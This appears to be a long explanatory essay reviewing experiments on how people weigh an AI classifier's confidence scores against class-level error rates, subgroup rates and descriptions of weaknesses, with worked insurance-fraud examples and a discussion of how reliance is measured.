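Each figure could have changed jurors' minds for a good reason. A radiologist who agreed with a negative result looks less careless if only 1% of the tool's negative results are wrong, and one who overruled a positive result looks more reasonable if some of the tool's positive results are false. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that the error rates made jurors "more radiologist friendly".

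Jurors were more lenient after hearing either rate, so another possible explanation is that hearing any error rate has this effect, whatever its size. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary the size of the rate. Jurors who paid attention to it should be harder on a radiologist who overruled a tool with very few false positives than on one who overruled a tool with many.

The university's article also shows how easy it is to get the denominator of such a rate wrong. It describes the false omission rate as the proportion of AI results that were wrongly negative, but the rate is a proportion of the negative results only. The mistake would matter little for the insurer's model, since 40 missed frauds are 4% of all 1,000 claims and about 4.5% of the 895 that the model called honest. It would matter a great deal for false discoveries, because the 45 false flags are 4.5% of all claims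 but 43% of the flagged ones.

Mock jurors decide whether to blame someone for missing a bleed they know was there, whereas a radiologist reading a scan has to decide whether to believe the tool without knowing if there is a bleed. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's later study, which was also about perceived liability, this time looking at how the AI fitted into the radiologist's workflow. Both studies are about how people judge a radiologist's reliance on AI afterwards, not whether the error rates would have helped the radiologist find the bleed.

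## Whether people can combine an overall rate with a score for one case

In most of the alarm experiments, people had one number to act on. Someone who sees a class-level rate beside a confidence score has two, and could take either one for the chance that the prediction is right. Suppose a model flags a claim as fraud with 90% confidence, and the adjuster also knows that 60% of the model's fraud flags are correct. The adjuster then has to judge how likely this claim is to be fraud.

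The adjuster might ignore the 60%, much as people with base-rate neglect ignore how common something is. Or the adjuster might average the two figures and settle on 75%. If the confidence score is calibrated within each predicted class, 90% is the right answer and averaging is a mistake. These 400 flags show why:

| Confidence | Flags | Frauds | Share that are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
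| 50% | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| All flags | 400 | 240 | 60% |

Precision is only 60% because three quarters of the flags were right just half the time, and the model gave those flags 50% confidence. The 50% scores already account for these errors, so an adjuster who lowers the 90% score to 75% because of the low precision counts them again, against a flag they don't concern.

Base-rate neglect is considered a mistake because, in the usual examples, the specific figure doesn't account for the base rate. A patient who mistakes a breast cancer test's sensitivity for her chance of having the disease is wrong because sensitivity doesn't reflect how rare the disease is. A calibrated confidence score does reflect how common fraud is, at least among claims like those the developer used to calibrate it, so an adjuster who ignores the base rate and reads the score as the chance of fraud gets the right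 answer.

### When ignoring the rate is the mistake

An adjuster who ignores the precision will be misled if the model is overconfident. Suppose precision is still 60%, but the model's average confidence in its fraud flags is 80%. The scores are 20 points too high on average. If they are too high by the same amount at every level, a flag with 90% confidence has a 70% chance of being right. The adjuster who ignores the precision overestimates that chance by 20 points, while one who averages the 90% and the 60% gets 75%, which is only 5 points too high.

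| Average confidence in fraud flags | True chance for the 90% flag | Error from ignoring precision | Error from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | None | 15 points too low |
| 67.5% | 82.5% | 7.5 points too high | 7.5 points too low |
| 80% | 70% | 20 points too high | 5 points too high |

In general, write s for the score, p for the precision and d for the number of points by which the scores are too high. The true chance is s − d. Ignoring the precision gives an error of d, and averaging gives an error of (s − p) ÷ 2 − d in one direction or the other. Averaging is therefore closer when

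d > (s − p) ÷ 4.

With a score of 90% and a precision of 60%, averaging helps once the scores are more than 7.5 points too high.

The adjuster sees "90%" and "60%" in every row of the table. The rows differ in average confidence, which isn't on the screen. Someone who has used the model for months may roughly know the average, but a new user can't tell whether to ignore the precision or act on it.

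An experiment could distinguish the two habits. If people ignore the general figure, changing it should not change their decisions. If they average the two figures, both should affect their decisions, and confidence should have less effect than when it is shown alone. For example, with a precision of 60% and equal weights, confidence scores of 90% and 60% become estimates of 75% and 60%, so the difference shrinks from 30 points to 15. Apart from the salary experiment, the relevant studies paired confidence with a general figure other than a class-level rate.

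### Overall accuracy beside confidence

In the largest of these studies, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) asked 1,224 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants read a real profile, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. They also estimated how likely the model was to be right about that person.

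The model's prediction always came with a confidence score and a reminder of its accuracy on earlier data. The researchers varied three things between groups:

- Confidence was either low on every profile (50% to 80%) or high on every profile (80% to 100%).
- Stated accuracy, the figure in the reminder, was either 60% or 90%.
- Observed accuracy, the model's score on the first 20 profiles, was either 55% or 95%. Participants learned it only after finishing those profiles, and then saw it beside every prediction for the next 20.

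The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of a high level of each figure compared with a low one. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The first two rows cover the groups whose model was right on 55% of the first 20 profiles.

| Figure | Stage | Belief that the predictions were right | Switching to the model's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | First 20 | 0.72 | 0.15 (may be zero) | No effect found |
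| Stated accuracy | First 20 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Confidence | Last 20 | 0.56 | No effect found | No effect found |
| Stated accuracy | Last 20 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (may be zero) |
| Observed accuracy | Last 20 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

People took the general figures into account even when they also had a score for each case. They switched more often when the model's stated accuracy was higher, and its observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching.

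People also did not simply average confidence and stated accuracy. The middle of the high confidence range is 25 points above the middle of the low range, and the two stated accuracies are 30 points apart, so an even average would have moved people's beliefs by about 12 points for confidence and 15 for stated accuracy. In the first 20 profiles, the actual changes were 7.2 and 2.7 points. Each point of confidence therefore influenced belief about three times as much as each point of stated accuracy, and people presumably gave much of the remaining weight to their own opinion.

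Raising the model's confidence also increased people's certainty in its predictions more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. Averaging the two figures with fixed weights wouldn't produce this pattern. People seem instead to have used the stated accuracy to decide how seriously to take the confidence score, which is roughly what supporters of class-level rates hope for. The evidence is modest, though, because the interval for this effect just includes zero in one of the two sets of groups.

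Behaviour is harder to interpret than belief. Rechkemmer and Yin conclude that a model's accuracy influences whether people follow it more than its confidence does. This is clear for observed accuracy, but before participants learned the observed accuracy, the effects of confidence (0.15) and stated accuracy (0.17) on switching were almost the same size. In the supplementary material, they report that confidence at that stage accounted for about 11% of the variation in belief but only 0.5% of the variation in switching, while stated accuracy accounted for 0.8% of the variation in switching.

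People believed a confident model more but followed it no more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may switch to its prediction only once their belief passes some threshold, and a rise of a few points often won't be enough to reach it. The belief question may also have exaggerated the effect of confidence, because it asked for a number on the same scale as the score, so people could have started from the score and adjusted it. Another suggestion is that people see accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's estimate.

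The design may have weakened the effect on behaviour. Each participant saw only high confidence scores or only low ones, so nobody could compare a 95% prediction with a 55% prediction and rely less on the second. Participants in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues saw the whole range of confidence and no accuracy figure, and they used the model more often when its confidence was above 80%. Rechkemmer and Yin think their results differ from earlier ones because the earlier studies showed no accuracy figure, but the narrower range of scores could also explain the difference. They had no group that saw confidence without accuracy, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

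Their last 20 profiles show how people can go wrong by giving a general figure a lot of weight. The model was right on 16 of the 20 in every group, while participants alone were right about 63% of the time, so always taking the model's answer would have raised their accuracy by about 17 points. Yet people who had learned that the model scored 55% on the first 20 profiles switched to its answer much less often than people who had learned that it scored 95%. The researchers had selected the first profiles to produce those two scores, and even if they had selected them at random, a score of 55% on 20 cases would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way. People treated the score as a reliable measure of the model and turned down advice that was usually better than their own answer. Rechkemmer and Yin don't report final accuracy, so we don't know how much accuracy people lost by doing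 this.

It is also unclear whether people respond to the value of such a figure or just to its presence. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier study in which showing any accuracy figure made people rely on a model more, even when the figure was 50% on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment the value did matter, since everyone saw an accuracy figure and those who saw the higher one followed the model more.

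McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied pilots using a neural network that helped them detect and deal with in-flight icing. They were concerned that operators usually know only a system's overall reliability, which helps them little in deciding whether to follow its advice on a particular occasion. Their display showed the system's current confidence and how it had changed over time. Pilots' trust matched the system's performance better with this display than when they knew only its overall reliability. This favours showing confidence if a designer can show only one of the two, but it doesn't show how the overall figure affects people who already have the confidence score.

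### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

A low rate for a class beside high confidence scores suggests that the model is overconfident about that class. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people are told this directly, in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*.

In each of two experiments, 126 people looked at photographs and decided whether they showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw the answer and confidence of a simulated AI system, and could then change their answer. The system was right 70% of the time in every group. Its average confidence was 60% (which the researchers called unconfident), 70% (well calibrated) or 80% (overconfident), depending on the group, and individual scores varied by up to 15 points around that average. The researchers checked calibration only on average, so even the "well calibrated"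 system might have been miscalibrated at particular levels of confidence.

Participants worked through 10 practice photographs, answered a survey, and then worked through 30 photographs without feedback. In the first experiment, they got no feedback during practice either. In the second, they first read which kind of system they had, with an example. People with the overconfident system read that it might report 90% confidence but be correct only 70% of the time. Participants in this experiment were also shown the right answer after each practice photograph and the system's accuracy at the end of practice.

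| System's average confidence | Information about calibration | Participants who identified the miscalibration | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% | No | – | 57% | 11.9 |
| 70% | Yes | – | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 |

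Without the information, most people thought a miscalibrated system was well calibrated. They relied too much on the overconfident system and too little on the unconfident one. In both cases, they gained much less from the system's help than people who used the well-calibrated one.

The information did what it was meant to do for people's understanding. About three quarters of them could now say which way the scores were wrong. But their decisions hardly improved. With the overconfident system, over-reliance fell from 41% to 32% and under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy did not change significantly. With the unconfident system, none of the measures of behaviour changed significantly. (Li and colleagues don't make clear what each rate is a share of, and the rates can't all be shares of the same disagreements, so the changes are more informative than the levels.)

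People could have done better by subtracting 10 points from each score, since they knew from practice that the system was right about 70% of the time and could see that its scores averaged about 80%. If the scores differed between groups only by that amount, the adjusted scores would have matched the well-calibrated ones. People who saw the well-calibrated scores gained about 12 points, while those who had to make the adjustment themselves gained 8. The example they read may have made the adjustment harder, because it described a gap of 20 points, twice the real one.

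More surprisingly, trust in the unconfident system's predictions also fell when people learned that its scores were too low, from 5.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before. For the overconfident system, trust fell from 5.2 to 4.4. Learning that a system's scores are too low is a reason to follow it more. Averaging the score with the accuracy would also lead people to follow it more, since the midpoint between a score of 60% and an accuracy of 70% is higher than the score. People seem to have taken a fault in the scores as a fault in the predictions. Li and colleagues suggest that people judged the system as they would a coworker, whose overconfidence can look like arrogance and whose lack of confidence can look like lack of skill.

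The experiments can't show which part of the information caused the loss of trust. Participants in the second experiment read the statement about calibration and also saw the system get some photographs wrong, and the mistakes alone could have lowered their trust. However, people with the well-calibrated system also saw its mistakes, and their trust did not fall significantly. This suggests that the miscalibration, or the description of it, was the main cause.

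These results are discouraging for class-level rates, but not decisive. In the salary experiment, people read a sentence giving a success rate and had to notice for themselves any conflict with the confidence scores, whereas Li and colleagues told people outright that the system was "overconfident" or "unconfident". A rate of 91% doesn't sound like a criticism, and people who saw it switched to that prediction more readily than people who didn't. The experiments do show that people can know a score is too high or too low and still be unable to correct for it. Recalibrating the scores before anyone sees them avoids this problem.

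### Repeating a doubt that is already in the score

Double counting is easiest to detect when the extra information describes uncertainty that the first figure already includes. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Balancing the Unknown*, with 80 people who estimated house prices. After a first estimate, everyone saw a price range from a simulated AI system, with a wider range meaning more uncertainty. The range already reflected both uncertainty due to variation in house prices (aleatoric uncertainty) and uncertainty due to gaps in the system's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), but half the participants also saw a separate label for each, from "very low" to "very high".

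The researchers measured how far people moved towards the middle of the range:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (middle of the range − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and ends at $350,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average was 0.48 for people who saw only the range and 0.45 for people who also saw the labels, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.315).

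That average could hide double counting. Each participant with labels saw every combination of the two once, so if people moved further towards the advice when the labels were low and less far when they were high, the average would barely change. In an analysis they call exploratory, Holstein and colleagues looked only at cases with high or very high uncertainty and found that people who saw the labels rejected the advice more often. The difference was significant for aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026) and just short of significant for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). When both labels were "very high", the typical participant ignored the advice completely.

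This result is consistent with double counting but doesn't prove it. The labels told participants where the uncertainty came from, which the range did not, and a person might reasonably reject advice from a system that knows little about the kind of house being priced. The participants don't seem to have reasoned that way, since they responded to the two kinds of uncertainty about equally. Still, the study did not measure whether they were right to reject the advice. Both labels also changed from house to house, so the study tests whether people count the same uncertainty twice, not how they weigh an overall rate against a score for one case.

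In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount, or a lot. Both amounts helped people form an accurate picture of the system, but the larger amount didn't make the system seem more transparent. The researchers favour the moderate amount. Their result is about how much uncertainty information to show, and a short class-level rate might well fit within a moderate display.

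### One figure for cases like this one

A designer can spare users from combining two figures by giving them one that already accounts for both the class and the score. The sentence about 100 similar cases in the skin cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues came close to this, because it gave counts of correct predictions of one class that changed with the model's confidence.

To write such sentences, Cao and colleagues first had to calibrate the model. On 50 test images, calibration reduced the average error in its scores from 11 points to 6. Showing the calibrated scores as percentages was not significantly better than showing the original ones. Only the sentence led people to adjust how often they switched answers based on the model's confidence, though it didn't stop them from following wrong advice. Cao and colleagues also think it made people less inclined to stick to their first answer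 regardless of the evidence.

For the 400 fraud flags in the opening example, a plainer version would say, "Of 100 fraud flags with a score like this one, 90 were frauds." An adjuster who reads this doesn't need to average the score with the overall rate. The 60% precision for all flags is still correct, but it also covers 300 much weaker flags.

### The weaker response to confidence in the salary experiment

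People in these experiments used a general figure about the model when they had one, sometimes more than the score for the case, so base-rate neglect describes their behavior poorly. Averaging is closer, if it means giving both figures some weight rather than taking the midpoint. The weights seem to vary with the question, since confidence changed what people believed about a prediction more than the model's record did, but the record had more effect on whether they followed it.

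The salary experiment fits averaging better than neglect of the class-level rates. The difference in self-rated reliance between high-confidence and low-confidence predictions was 9.87% without the rates and 1.41% with them. If people had ignored the rates, the difference should have stayed about the same. If ratings of reliance rise in step with the estimated chance of being right, an even average would have halved the difference to about 5%, and a fall to 1.41% would mean that people gave the rate about 86% of the weight. With roughly 28 people in each group, though, the experiment can't show whether the weight was 86% or 50%, or whether people were averaging or simply distracted.

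In the group that also saw explanations, trust still rose with the model's confidence, and no fixed set of weights fits that group. People may weigh a rate differently depending on what else is on the screen, or the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

If people did average the rate and the confidence, the result probably misled them. Someone who saw a "More than 100K" prediction with 80% confidence and gave equal weight to the 59% rate on the screen would have put its chance of being right at about 70%. But if the model's recall for each class was the same in the trials as in the full data set, its "More" predictions were right more than 80% of the time, so that person would have been closer to the truth by ignoring the rate.

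## Whether the class is the right level at which to report errors

Even someone who weighed a class-level rate perfectly could go wrong if it didn't describe the case in front of them. The rate is an average over every prediction of a class, easy and hard alike. The insurer's model has a precision of 57% for fraud, but suppose its 105 flags fall on two kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Flags | Frauds | Precision |
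|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 65 | 52 | 80% |
| Travel | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All | 105 | 60 | 57% |

The 57% figure isn't accurate for either kind of claim. An adjuster who relies on it will lean slightly towards believing every flag, even though flags are usually right on car claims and usually wrong on travel claims.

A confidence score can hide the same split. If the model gave every flag 57% confidence, it would be calibrated within the fraud class, but the score would be 23 points too low for car claims and 37 points too high for travel claims. The precision of the whole class adds nothing to this score, but the precision for travel claims would add a great deal, and the adjuster can use it because the kind of claim is written on the file.

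*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) lists several tools that developers can use to look for such groups. One automatically searches a data set for parts where a model makes large errors.

### When only the hard cases reach a person

An organisation may accept a classifier's high-confidence predictions and send only the rest to a person. Suppose a model flags 200 claims as fraud, 100 with 95% confidence and 100 with 55%. It labels 800 claims honest, 700 with 95% confidence and 100 with 55%. The scores are calibrated within each predicted class, and adjusters see only the claims with 55% confidence, 200 in all.

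| | All 1,000 claims | The 200 sent to adjusters |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, fraud | 75% | 55% |
| Precision, honest | 90% | 55% |
| Recall, fraud | 65% | 55% |
| Recall, honest | 94% | 55% |

Rates from the full test set overstate how accurate the model is on the claims that adjusters see. An adjuster might read that "honest" verdicts are right 90% of the time, see 55% confidence beside one of them, and settle on a figure in between, such as 73%, when the true chance is 55%.

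The confidence score stays accurate here because the insurer chose the claims by the score itself. If the choice depends only on the predicted class c and the confidence p, then

P(correct | c, p, sent to a person) = P(correct | c, p).

The two sides can differ if the insurer chooses claims in some other way, for example by sending adjusters those that customers dispute. Confidence could then also be too high.

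The insurer could calculate the rates from referred claims only. But there are fewer of those, and it may take months to learn which were fraudulent.

Selection lowered the model's accuracy in the salary experiment too, from 82% on the test set to 75% on the profiles that people judged.

### When the data have changed since the test

Precision changes when fraud becomes more or less common, and recall changes too when the kind of fraud changes. Suppose 30 of next year's 100 frauds use a new scheme, and the model catches only 10% of those but still catches 60% of the rest. Recall falls to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, but the display will still show 60% until someone runs a new test.

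A model can be confident about a kind of case that was absent from its training data, so showing confidence does not reliably protect people from errors. One remedy is a separate warning that a case is unfamiliar. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed people a "reliability score" beside a model's assessment of a skin lesion. The score measures how consistently the model processes an image the same way as similar training images. One image had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11. A class-level rate would have been the same for that image as for a familiar one.

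Replacing the model also makes the old rates obsolete. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers repeat their analysis after each update and give users the new results, since people who have learned how the old model behaves may misjudge the new one.

### How small a group can be

Reporting errors for smaller groups within a class that is too broad leaves fewer test cases in each group, so chance has more influence on each group's rate. Suppose the test set contains 20 frauds of one kind and the model catches 12. Recall is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. That result could come from a model that misses most frauds of this kind or from one that catches three in four.

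This is the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual margin of error. For a share p of n cases, with z = 1.96, its ends are

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n).

| Frauds in the group | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 56% to 64% |

Comparing groups makes the problem worse. Suppose the insurer divides its 100 test frauds into five groups of 20, and the model's true recall is 60% in every group. By chance, measured recall will typically be about 73% in the best group and 47% in the worst. A designer who warned adjusters about the worst group would be treating a chance difference as a real one, and a second test would probably put that group near 60%.

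So a group can be too broad or too small, and the two kinds of error add up. When someone uses a group's rate as the chance that one prediction is right,

typical error² = variance of the true chances within the group + p(1 − p) ÷ n.

The first term shrinks as groups become more uniform, and the second grows as groups become smaller. For the 105 flags above, the typical error is about 30 points with a single precision figure, nearly all of it from mixing car and travel claims. With separate figures, it falls to 5 points for car claims and 6 for travel claims. But if the insurer divided the flags further, into groups of five, chance alone would raise the error to about 18 points.

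### Rates for clusters of similar cases

Papantonis and Belle propose reporting recall for smaller groups as a follow-up to the salary experiment. A developer would group similar cases into clusters and calculate recall for each cluster, which would show how performance varies within a class. They haven't tested the idea, and they warn that it requires users who are comfortable with numbers. Charts or verbal descriptions might suit other people better.

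Their test set had about 9,800 records. If 24% of those were high earners, there were roughly 2,300 of them, and dividing the records into 100 clusters would leave an average of 23 high earners in each. Many of the recall figures would then be about as uncertain as the 12 out of 20 above.

Cluster-level recall would also have the main fault of class-level recall, because users wouldn't know the person's true class. To judge a prediction, they would need to know what share of the model's predictions in the cluster are correct.

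Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested a rate of that kind in *Beyond Predictions*. They presented it as a way for an AI system to communicate its strengths and weaknesses, but participants saw a number labelled "AI accuracy for similar individuals". The 272 US participants judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The model, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees and was right on 80% of test records.

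To form the groups, the researchers trained another decision tree to predict where the forest would be wrong. Each end point of the tree became a group of similar people. The errors were hard to predict. Their best tree scored 66% on data with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, where guessing would score 50%.

The tree had 517 nodes, which makes 259 end groups if every split divides a group in two. The researchers had about 138,000 training records, or about 530 per group, enough to estimate a success rate to within 3 or 4 percentage points. An insurer with 1,000 test claims would have about four per group. Behzad and colleagues don't say which records they used for the rates. If they used training records, the rates would be too high for new people, because the forest was right on 90% of the records it was trained on.

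Participants did 10 practice profiles and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned the right answer after each one. The model was right on 32 of the 40.

| Help shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

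Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. Those two differed by less than half a profile out of 40, well within the range of chance. Showing only the overall accuracy made little difference, so people appear to have benefited from a figure that changed from case to case, whether it was the model's confidence or the rate for a small group.

Both figures also misled people when the figures themselves were wrong. The researchers chose the model's eight errors so that the figures were suitably low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. The next table shows the odds that people followed the model relative to those for people who saw only its prediction, so a value of 2 means that the odds were twice as high. The values are calculated from the published regression results.

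| Model's prediction | With confidence | With accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, with a high figure | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Behzad and colleagues conclude that the rate for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than confidence did. The results in the table are in that direction, but the differences between the two groups on wrong predictions were not statistically significant.

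The experiment also doesn't show whether the rate would help people who already see confidence, because nobody saw both. The researchers chose only profiles on which the two figures agreed, meaning that both were above 80% or both were below it. This excluded the profiles on which the figures disagreed, where a second figure is most useful. Research on language models has the same gap, since no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown users of a language-model assistant its accuracy by topic next to its confidence.

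### Describing weaknesses in words

A description can explain how the model goes wrong, which neither a rate nor a corrected confidence score can do. Cabrera and colleagues give the example of an image-captioning system that often describes mountain climbing as skiing. Someone who knows this can check a "skiing" caption by looking for skis. If they saw only a confidence of 60%, they would know to be careful but not what to look for.

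Descriptions also suit the way errors cluster, because they can identify a group much narrower than a class by something the user can see, such as a short review or a blurred photograph. They don't need a second percentage, which people could average with the first. Cabrera and colleagues recommend simple descriptions that tell people when and how to overrule the model. They also recommend covering only common or serious weaknesses, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

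Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers can't count on fixing the weakness, because nobody can reliably repair a single fault in a neural network. Developers report that fixing one problem can create others, and the extra training data may be expensive or hard to find. A developer could still lower the confidence scores for the weak group, as for a weak class, but the user would then lose the hint about which things the model confuses.

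Their experiment tested a plainer version of the idea. The 225 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. In each task, a third worked alone, a third saw an AI system's answers, and a third also saw descriptions of its weaknesses. The researchers made up the system's answers so that they could control its mistakes:

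| Cases | Number | System's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | 20 | 95% |
| First weak group | 5 | 40% |
| Second weak group | 5 | 20% |
| All | 30 | 73% |

The weak groups included reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. When a case belonged to one, participants in the third condition also read a warning. For reviews, the warning gave the system's accuracy on that group, such as 20%. For satellite images and birds, it gave how often the system mixed up the two classes in question, such as 80% of the time. So these descriptions were mostly subgroup rates written as sentences. Nobody saw a confidence score, and everyone with the system's help had read that it was 90% accurate.

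On the reviews (by 6 to 22 points) and the birds (by 0 to 16 points), people with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. The difference was not significant on the satellite images, where people were right about 90% of the time without help. The more relevant comparison is with people who saw the system's answers but no descriptions, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those two groups in any task.

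The descriptions did help with two similar species of woodpecker. People shown only the system's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, presumably because they accepted its mistakes. People who also read the description did as well as those working alone, so the warning prevented this harm in a case where people could see the difference between the species themselves.

Participants judging the reviews could have gained much more from the descriptions than they did. With only two possible answers, a person who reverses every answer from a model that is right 20% of the time will be right 80% of the time. A participant who followed the system on the main group and reversed it on both weak groups would have got 19 + 3 + 4 answers right, or 26 out of 30 (87%). Yet participants' average accuracy was below 73% in every condition, and the descriptions did not significantly improve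 accuracy on either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues think this was probably because the descriptions didn't give people enough to act on. Reversing the model's answer may be too strange a rule for people to follow without being told to, and a person who can't recognise a fake review has no other way to use the warning.

Cabrera and colleagues also argue that descriptions made people rely more on the system when no warning appeared. The system was right on 95% of those cases, so relying on it more would have been sensible. But they report no significant difference on those cases between people who had descriptions and people who had only the system's answers, so the evidence for this second benefit is weak. Descriptions may also take time to learn. People who had them became more accurate over the 30 cases, by about 0.6 points per case for reviews and 0.3 for birds, though this result was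 exploratory.

An organisation could not reproduce two of the tasks exactly, because the warnings depended on the true class of each image, which the researchers had but a working system would not. The weak groups for satellite images and birds were pairs of classes, such as clouds and glaciers, and the warning appeared whenever the image truly belonged to one of them. A working system could attach the warning only to predictions of "cloud" or "glacier", so a cloud classified as neither would get no warning. Describing a weak group by visible features, such as the length of a review, avoids this problem.

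### Warning people about a model's limits

A developer can also explain a model's limits before people start using it. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 adults in the UK, who each rated 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. Each prediction came with the reliability score described earlier and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. The participants didn't learn which predictions were right.

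Everyone read one of five versions of an introduction. One had no example predictions. Three had two examples each, either both with high confidence, both with low confidence, or one of each. The fifth also had one of each, plus a note that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's output.

People who read about this weakness trusted the individual predictions more than people who saw no examples, with average ratings of 0.73 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated the predictions' accuracy to be higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.69. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, however, people trusted a system less after learning that its confidence scores were wrong. Ventura and colleagues' participants may have credited the developers with openness or felt better informed. The examples could also have contributed, because trust did not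 differ significantly between the group that read about the weakness and the three groups that saw only examples.

The researchers then compared the ratings with six measures of the model's performance. Some of these, including accuracy, precision and recall, covered only the 15 cases that a person had seen. Ratings of individual predictions came closest to accuracy, and did not differ significantly from it in any of the five groups. Scores on a general trust questionnaire came closest to recall, with no significant difference in four of the five groups.

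This doesn't mean people can sense a model's recall. Participants saw no recall figure and couldn't have worked one out without the right answers. A typical trust rating of around 70% is likely to be close to one of the six measures, and Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that the match may be chance.

They also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they read. For ratings of individual predictions, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between a person's trust and the model's performance, while the introduction explained only about 3%. But the model performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same rating. The cases and the introduction had similar effects on the ratings themselves, explaining 6.4% and 5.4% of the variation. The study recorded only ratings,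 so it can't show whether a warning about limits helps people decide when to follow the model.

### Guidance on what people and AI each do well

Knowing that a prediction is doubtful isn't enough to decide what to do about it, because the decision also depends on how likely the person is to be right without the model. Confidence scores, class-level rates and descriptions of a model's weaknesses all leave this out.

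In *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) report a pre-registered experiment that gave different participants different kinds of help. Showing the AI system's uncertainty did not improve the joint performance of person and system, compared with showing only its recommendations. It also didn't improve people's understanding of the system, even though the researchers had designed the displays with users' numeracy and familiarity with the format in mind.

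Another group saw the AI system's uncertainty and guidance on the capabilities of both people and the system. This significantly improved correct self-reliance (rightly keeping to one's own judgment) and improved overall performance "to some extent". Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to testing whether a description of strengths and weaknesses helps people who already see how sure the model is about each case. But because the guidance also covered people, the improvement may have come from what participants learned about themselves.

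Schäfer and colleagues also explored what else might affect performance, and found that the difficulty and type of case seemed to matter but people's numeracy did not. This is mildly encouraging for cluster-level rates, since Papantonis and Belle's main worry about them was that many users would struggle with the numbers.

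## Whether a change in reliance is an improvement

Showing people an extra number can change what they do without making them right more often. In the salary experiment, seeing class-level rates changed which predictions people switched to, and Papantonis and Belle present this as an added benefit of showing both figures. It was a benefit only if people followed more of the right predictions or fewer of the wrong ones, and many measures of reliance can't be used to tell whether they did.

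### What each measure can show

When a person and a model disagree in a two-class task, one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* names the four things that can happen next:

| Right at first | Person keeps their answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Model | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Correct AI reliance |

The switching rate combines both outcomes in the right-hand column, the good switches and the bad ones. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two rates that keep the rows apart:

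relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Someone who always switches to the model's answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. If a display raises one rate and lowers the other by a similar amount, it has probably changed how willing people are to follow the model without making them better at telling when they should.

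Other common measures leave out different things:

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often final answers match the model's | Whether the person would have given the same answer anyway |
| Switching rate | How often people give up their own answer | Whether they were right to |
| Self-reported reliance | How much people think they used the model | Whether using it helped |
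| Trust scale | People's attitude to the model | What they do |
| Accuracy after switching | How often switches were right | Whether people should have kept their other answers |
| Final accuracy | How often people end up right | Whether they owe it to the model or to a better first answer |

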